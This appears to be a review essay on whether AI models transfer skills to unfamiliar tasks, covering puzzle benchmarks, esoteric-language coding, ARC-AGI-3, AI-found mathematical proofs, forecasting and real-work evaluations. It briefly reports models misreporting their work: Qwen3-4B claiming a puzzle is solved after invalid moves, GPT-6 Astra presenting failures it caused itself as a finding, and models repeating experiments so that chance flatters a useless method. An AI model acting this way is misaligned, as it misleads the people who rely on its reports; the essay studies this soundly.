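The best-known dispute over such tests began in June 2025 with The Illusion of Thinking, a study by researchers at Apple. They wanted puzzles they could make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, n disks are stacked in order of size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must go back on top of it. The minimum number of moves T(n) is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

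Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Claude was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the difficulty increased, on this puzzle and three others. Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models with few disks, but reasoning models did better with a medium number.

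Two other results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it began to write less reasoning, although it was far from its output limit. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, because a full list of moves for a large tower does not fit in the permitted output. If a move takes about ten tokens, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. Failures at thirteen or more disks therefore should not count against the models. But eight disks need only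 about 2,600 tokens, so the limit does not explain why the models started having trouble there.

Small, steady errors explain more of it. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 127 moves in 28% and 255 moves in 8%. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. Such errors would also explain why including the procedure in the prompt did not help, since the models could probably already produce it but made mistakes carrying it out. However, Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which does not fit a constant error rate, because the first mistake should then come at about the same point in both. In Tong and colleagues' map experiment, networks also failed on long paths more often than their errors on the parts would predict.

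The Comment also reported a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. This confirms that they knew the method, but it is poor evidence of transfer, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the program must occur many times in the training data.

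Another objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too. With more than three pairs, the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero, the same as one that wrote nonsense. This is a clear fault in the test, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Claude also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of the larger river crossings are rare on the web, which would make familiarity matter more than length.

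*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reran both puzzles in July 2025. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer does not fully explain their difficulty. On solvable river crossings, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The paper also suggests that models write less on the hardest puzzles because they implicitly recognise that they cannot finish. That would be a form of recognising their own limits, but a shorter chain of thought is weak evidence for it, and a model that recognised its limits should ideally say so.

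*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model working without extended reasoning, had to solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves, then put a large disk on a smaller one. It continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that all the disks had reached their destination.

All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments are good evidence that those models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, but much weaker evidence that they could not reason. They also don't show at what length a newer model would fail.

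### Ordinary tasks in esoteric programming languages

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench, published in March 2026, tests whether models can solve 80 ordinary programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, in five languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid, and execution can move through it in four directions. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from functions applied to functions, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play. All five can express any program that Python can. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

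The researchers tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and gave them the documentation for each language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels. Three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. Letting a model see the results of its program and try again up to five times helped somewhat more.

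These languages are difficult by design as well as rare, so the results do not establish that the models had memorised Python and could not program in general. Few experienced programmers could write a sorting program in Brainfuck without running it. The score of zero on Whitespace is also doubtful, because the researchers' interpreter rejected many programs for containing visible characters, which the language's definition says to ignore.

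In June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Coding agents are models run inside software that lets them edit files and run code. An agent could test its programs any number of times and submit each solution up to three times. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

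| Language | Documentation only | With three examples | With feedback from running the code | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | not tested |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% over the four languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then tested the output and corrected the generator. For example, to add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

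When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus went from 64 to 27. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so working in a familiar language was what helped, whichever language it was. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6% in the earlier study, presumably because it could test its programs freely.

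The agents had to work out how Brainfuck behaves before they could write a useful generator. Arguably, the result still does not show that they can think in Brainfuck, because they turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, but human programmers do the same when they write a compiler. The models had not changed between March and June, so the earlier scores measured what they could write with little or no testing, rather than the limit of what they could do in an unfamiliar language.

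But tools alone were not enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%, although the six agents in the study were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real Python projects. Written advice to use generators hardly helped the weaker agents. A small library of Python functions for building generators, taken from Opus's work and containing no solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini. Haiku still ranked near the bottom with the same library. Extra test runs helped only the agents that were already making progress.

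## Abstract puzzles and games built to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

The programming language Brainfuck is rarely used, but AI developers can still collect its rules from the web as training data. The designers of the ARC-AGI tests invent their own tasks and keep many of them secret. The idea goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. By this definition, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a program may need millions of practice games to play Go superbly. Chollet therefore wanted tasks that no test taker had practised and that required only knowledge everyone has.

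*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the newest version, lists that knowledge, which includes object persistence, simple geometry such as inside and outside, basic physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The newest tasks contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so players don't need to know, for example, that green means "go".

### Coloured grids

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule for changing a grid. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the "before" grids might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps. In the "after" grids, the black cells inside the closed outlines have turned yellow. The rule is to fill enclosed areas with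 yellow, whatever the shape of the outline. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, though OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

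The puzzles have since become more familiar to models. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that this has probably happened, deliberately or not. It reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as rows of digits, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

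### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and may press a key, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The official prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest is only instructions on how to reply.

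Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. In tu93, for example, the player must find a route through a maze with guards and patrols, learn how combat works, and predict where the patrols will go. The games have codes for names because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 hidden. Of the hidden games, 55 are for the foundation's annual competition. The other 55, called semi-private, are for testing commercial models. This testing carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the providers'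 servers. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

### Scoring by actions

The score compares how many actions the AI and people need when they first meet a game. For a level that the AI completes more slowly than the human baseline,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the AI's number of actions. If people need 20 actions and the AI needs 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64%. If it needs 40, it scores 25%. Finishing faster than the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a score of 64% on the last level adds about 18 points to the score for the game, while the same result on the first level adds 3.

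A middling total therefore doesn't show whether a model finished the games inefficiently or got stuck partway. A model that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, and one that matches people on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores 29%. A very low total is easier to interpret, because matching people on only the first level of every six-level game would give almost 5%.

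The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out those who gave up. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

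The score depends only on actions in the game, not on reasoning, running code or their cost. The foundation's human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. The best run by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the hidden games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The table shows the launch score and later results. The standard harness is the same for every provider, while the adapter uses each provider's own features for preserving a model's reasoning and managing long histories.

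| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

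Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the December scores and the results of the year's competition, which the foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's rules bar internet access during scoring, so competitors cannot call on models such as Claude or GPT. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on hidden puzzles. The previous year's winners had scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Three other teams passed 85%, and a model with only 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

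### The dispute over harnesses

In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. This left Sol with a record of its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

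OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The weights were the same, so the low score was partly due to the harness. The 38.3% should not be compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, as it was in coverage at the time, because the two scores apparently come from different sets of games.

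Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses designed for the benchmark but had no objection to general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It argues that the standard harness allows fair comparisons because it gives every model the same interface, and that it supplies everything needed to solve a game. The model can write down information it will need later, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with that.

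Astra's results suggest that the lost reasoning is only part of the problem. Its score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, but with the adapter it ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. With reasoning turned off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably comes from better handling of long histories.

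The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses built for its games. Before the launch, it paid researchers to develop harnesses using three public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not had access to. Scores were close to either 0% or 100%. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the example supports a weaker claim, that the harness transferred to one new game but not to another.

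The score of 97.1% also shows that Opus could read the grids and play well with the right support. The adapter score is more useful for judging whether a model can learn new rules, since a player with no usable memory can fail for reasons unrelated to learning. The standard score is a better guide to how well a model decides what to write down.

### Learning through notes and programs

A model with fixed weights can learn a game only by storing information outside its weights. Winners of earlier ARC competitions used test-time training, which updates a model's weights on each task before it answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs without test-time training, using a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. The agent guesses the game's rules, tries a short batch of actions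 and compares the result with its guess. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after earlier text has dropped out of its context.

This entry scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder used reinforcement learning to train the weights for one submission in each track, but he trained on records of earlier play, never on the test games. He attributes the high score to a combination of many design and training choices, so the result doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

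Astra developed a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms. When it could also run code, it wrote separate programs for the maze, combat and patrols in the game tu93, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

Harnesses that require this kind of checking score very well. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. The researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt, and the games were open for anyone to study. General coding tools account for some of these gains. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026),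 Sol scored 61.1% as an ordinary coding agent and 93.3% in a harness that had it model the game world. Both setups had the same access to files and code, but the second used more computation.

*Schema* (2026), a fuller study of Zeng and colleagues' harness, removes its parts one at a time. In one game, an agent that kept its rules in prose needed 1,219 actions for a level that took 279 when the rules were a program. In another case, the program correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but knowing the rules was not enough to play well, and without automatic planning the agent took 233 actions instead of 65. Without automatic checking, an agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station and continued for 42 actions after the game contradicted this, until it ran out of energy. Across ten games, 58% of the unchecked agent's actions came after such a contradiction.

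These agents do not reliably distinguish what they have established from what they have guessed. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It recorded the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and then treated it as fact. The scoring may encourage this, because testing a rule by experiment uses up actions and analysing old moves does not. Finishing a level does not prove a guess right either. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that several explanations can still fit after a win, and only a later level may show which is right.

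### What solving the games shows

Before 2026, Chollet held that language models without reasoning only retrieve and interpolate. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that reasoning models can adapt to some new tasks, but only where they have enough knowledge of the field and get exact feedback on their answers. It says human reasoning does not have these limits. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this view. Astra learned the hidden games with fewer actions than most people who completed them, even though the games came with no instructions, differed from the public ones and gave little feedback until the player finished a level.

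However, developers may have trained their models on many invented games in the same style, as the foundation suspects they did with the grid puzzles. Outsiders cannot check this for Astra. Such training would not supply the rules of a particular hidden game, but it could teach a model which kinds of rule to expect. The results also fit the view that models recombine familiar parts, because the games are built from mazes, switches and moving objects and get harder by combining them.

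Part of the earlier difficulty may have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible, and in these people were no longer more efficient than models. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial logic exactly, so they may also have been easier in other ways. In a separate text game, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed two of eight levels without the rules and seven with them, so most but not all of its difficulty in that game came from having to discover the rules.

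The games also make hypotheses unusually easy to check. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one failed prediction refutes a rule. Where chance or other people affect the outcome, a failed prediction may be only weak evidence against a rule. Every game has a goal that its designers chose. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not regard Astra as a general intelligence. The score doesn't measure self-knowledge, because nobody asks the model how sure it is of a rule or whether it expects to finish.

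The games test whether a system can learn within one environment, but not whether it keeps improving over a long series of different tasks. *Continual-ARC* (2026) is meant to measure that, using newly written puzzle rules. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 116 candidate rules for it, and a language model may find rules invented by another model easier than rules written by a person. Weaker models still have trouble with the old puzzles. In a check for the same study, GLM-5.3 Flash solved 6 of 26 test items from ARC-AGI-1 at a medium reasoning setting.

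The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than games, because a program can check whether a player has won but cannot, in general, check whether an idea is new and worth having.

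## Open problems, forecasts and paid work: evidence from use in the world

A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found when it was trained, or the result of an election that had not yet taken place. Outsiders can therefore use open problems and forecasts to test a commercial model without knowing what it was trained on. One exception is an "open" problem that somebody had already solved in an obscure paper, but this is unlikely for a famous conjecture.

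A model that solves a famous open problem gives a new answer, but it has probably trained on a large literature about the problem, which may include every method the solution needs.

### Three proofs from autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the zeros of the zeta function within a certain vertical strip all lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with internal Claude models. According to Alpöge's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he guided the approach, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

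The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean's community certified it the next day. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, which is easy when the statement is short. In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result, that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip. The formal statement of that result takes nine lines, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*.

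Andreas Maier describes another OpenAI proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ operations, so doubling n means eight times the work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI published a faster method in October, which outside researchers re-proved, and in November added a proof that no method can beat n^2.25. Together, these results put the exponent at 2.25, so doubling n means about 4.8 times the work for very large matrices. The model cannot have reached this answer by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training text.

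The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing slightly more is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October, with a Lean certificate.

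Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a redundant way of writing down a possible solution, so that checking a few places will probably expose a false one. She said the proof used neither of two established codes. Her husband published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) the day after the release, when apparently no human had understood more than a few of the new proofs. The code may therefore turn out to be closer to known ones than it first looked.

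### Counting the successes

As late as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough". By early December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved within six months, according to djbinder, who ranks problems by how often papers mention them. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in one year was four.

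Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, single cases that break a conjecture, made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also give a share of about a fifth, 78 of 372, for the problems in OpenAI's October release. Most of the AI results were therefore not counterexamples, even though a computer can search for them by trying a great many cases.

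The share is only a rough guide to how much a model searched, because finding a counterexample can also require ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

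The counts give little information about failures. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. It published its prompts for only ten. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed.

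A full list of failures would help locate the limits of transfer. If most of the unsolved problems were in fields with few published papers, for example, that would suggest that the model depends on having many methods to draw on. Without such a list, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed because it had too few methods to draw on or because the problems were hard.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known methods

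A model may solve an unseen problem by combining familiar methods in a new way. Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, describes the proofs as brute force, with thousands of chatbots trying combinations of existing constructs until some sequence of steps passes every check.

This does not fit most of the October results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Blind search would make almost no progress with that many tokens. Suppose each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and each step of a proof offers ten plausible moves. Twenty million tokens would then allow 1,000 attempts, enough to try every sequence of just three moves. The model must have been good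 at choosing which sequences to try, which is a large part of mathematical skill.

Recombination guided by good judgement is a more plausible description. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and recalled the common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks that they apply repeatedly.

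Other proofs fit the description less well. One example is the new code, as Moshkovitz describes it. Another is the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Researchers had been stuck because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof avoids that step.

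Recombination may still fairly describe much of this work, but it no longer separates models from mathematicians. To treat it as a limit on models, a critic would have to name in advance a problem that recombination cannot solve, and famous open problems were the obvious candidates. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, objects to people who call each new result unsurprising and then ask for the next one.

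Some mathematicians point to parts of their work that these proofs do not test. Nicholas Williams notes in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. People had already stated the problems above precisely, so the proofs do not show whether models can find good problems.

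### A test with a comparison

To measure how much a proof depends on particular papers, researchers would need a second model with the same training except for those papers. Nobody has published such a comparison for the mathematical results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a rough equivalent in machine learning, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked for a new way of improving a language model after pre-training. For comparison, it used SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

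On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements outside the task, and even that seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better. Noisy experiments make this possible, whereas the proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof with a comparable flaw.

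The researchers also tested newer models that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning it. Remembering the idea probably helped, though Astra is also a stronger model than Sol. Astra still scored below the original technique, so a failure to invent it does not fully explain the older models' poor results. The test covers only one technique, and another might have given a different result.

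### Forecasting

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a forecasting bot is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude in a harness that guides it through a long research process. In the table, a score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

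| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But that comparison included only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking.

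In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in August, partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

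Stories about trading profits are weaker evidence. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories would circulate even if most bots did badly.

Forecasting is a fairly mild test of transfer because, although the outcomes are new, many questions are new instances of a familiar task, such as predicting whether a government will fall or a price will pass some level. The average scores do not show how well bots predict unprecedented events. They do give some evidence about self-knowledge, because forecasters state probabilities and a badly overconfident bot would lose points.

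### A robot and a new video game

General language models can also control simulated robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This would be impressive transfer from text to movement if the model had not trained on similar simulations, but outsiders cannot check whether it had. The simulation also leaves out some of the difficulties of controlling a physical robot.

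Epoch AI tried to separate skill from prior knowledge by using Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly a decade old, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. Astra's win rate was therefore a fifth of theirs in the original and more than a third in the sequel, so its results do not depend only on what people had written about the original. However, the two games share much, so playing the sequel is closer to handling a new combination of familiar elements than to learning a new rule.

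### Staff work and freelance projects

Models do worse when they have to produce work that an employer or a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out. Some of that increase may come from better harnesses. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

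In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers would have rejected every task or returned it for revision if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, and again none met the standard for employees.

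In October, the models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information. In-context learning seems to have failed here, although the model could presumably have described the style.

Astra's mistake is more relevant to whether models know their limits. It set up a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games almost perfectly, but in those games a wrong guess about the rules soon leads to a failed prediction. In the experiment, Astra got no such sign that its own settings were at fault.

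These results do not show that the models fail because the work is unfamiliar. Charts and research plans are common in training data, and the difficulty may lie in standards that are hard to put into words. The October test also did not compare the models with new hires given one attempt and no help, and good employees often have to revise their work too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and this choice makes the models look worse. Epoch now partly automates that step.

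## Asking models how sure they are: questions, tasks and refusals

Forecasting bots give probabilities for elections and prices. Researchers can also ask a model for a probability about itself, such as the chance that its last answer is right or that it will complete a task it has not started.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the researchers ask a model a question, such as which river flows through Baghdad, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The larger models tended to give right answers a higher P(True) than wrong ones, and they did better if they first saw several of their own attempts at the question.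 Disagreement among the attempts, such as four naming the Tigris and one the Euphrates, is a useful hint about whether an answer is right.

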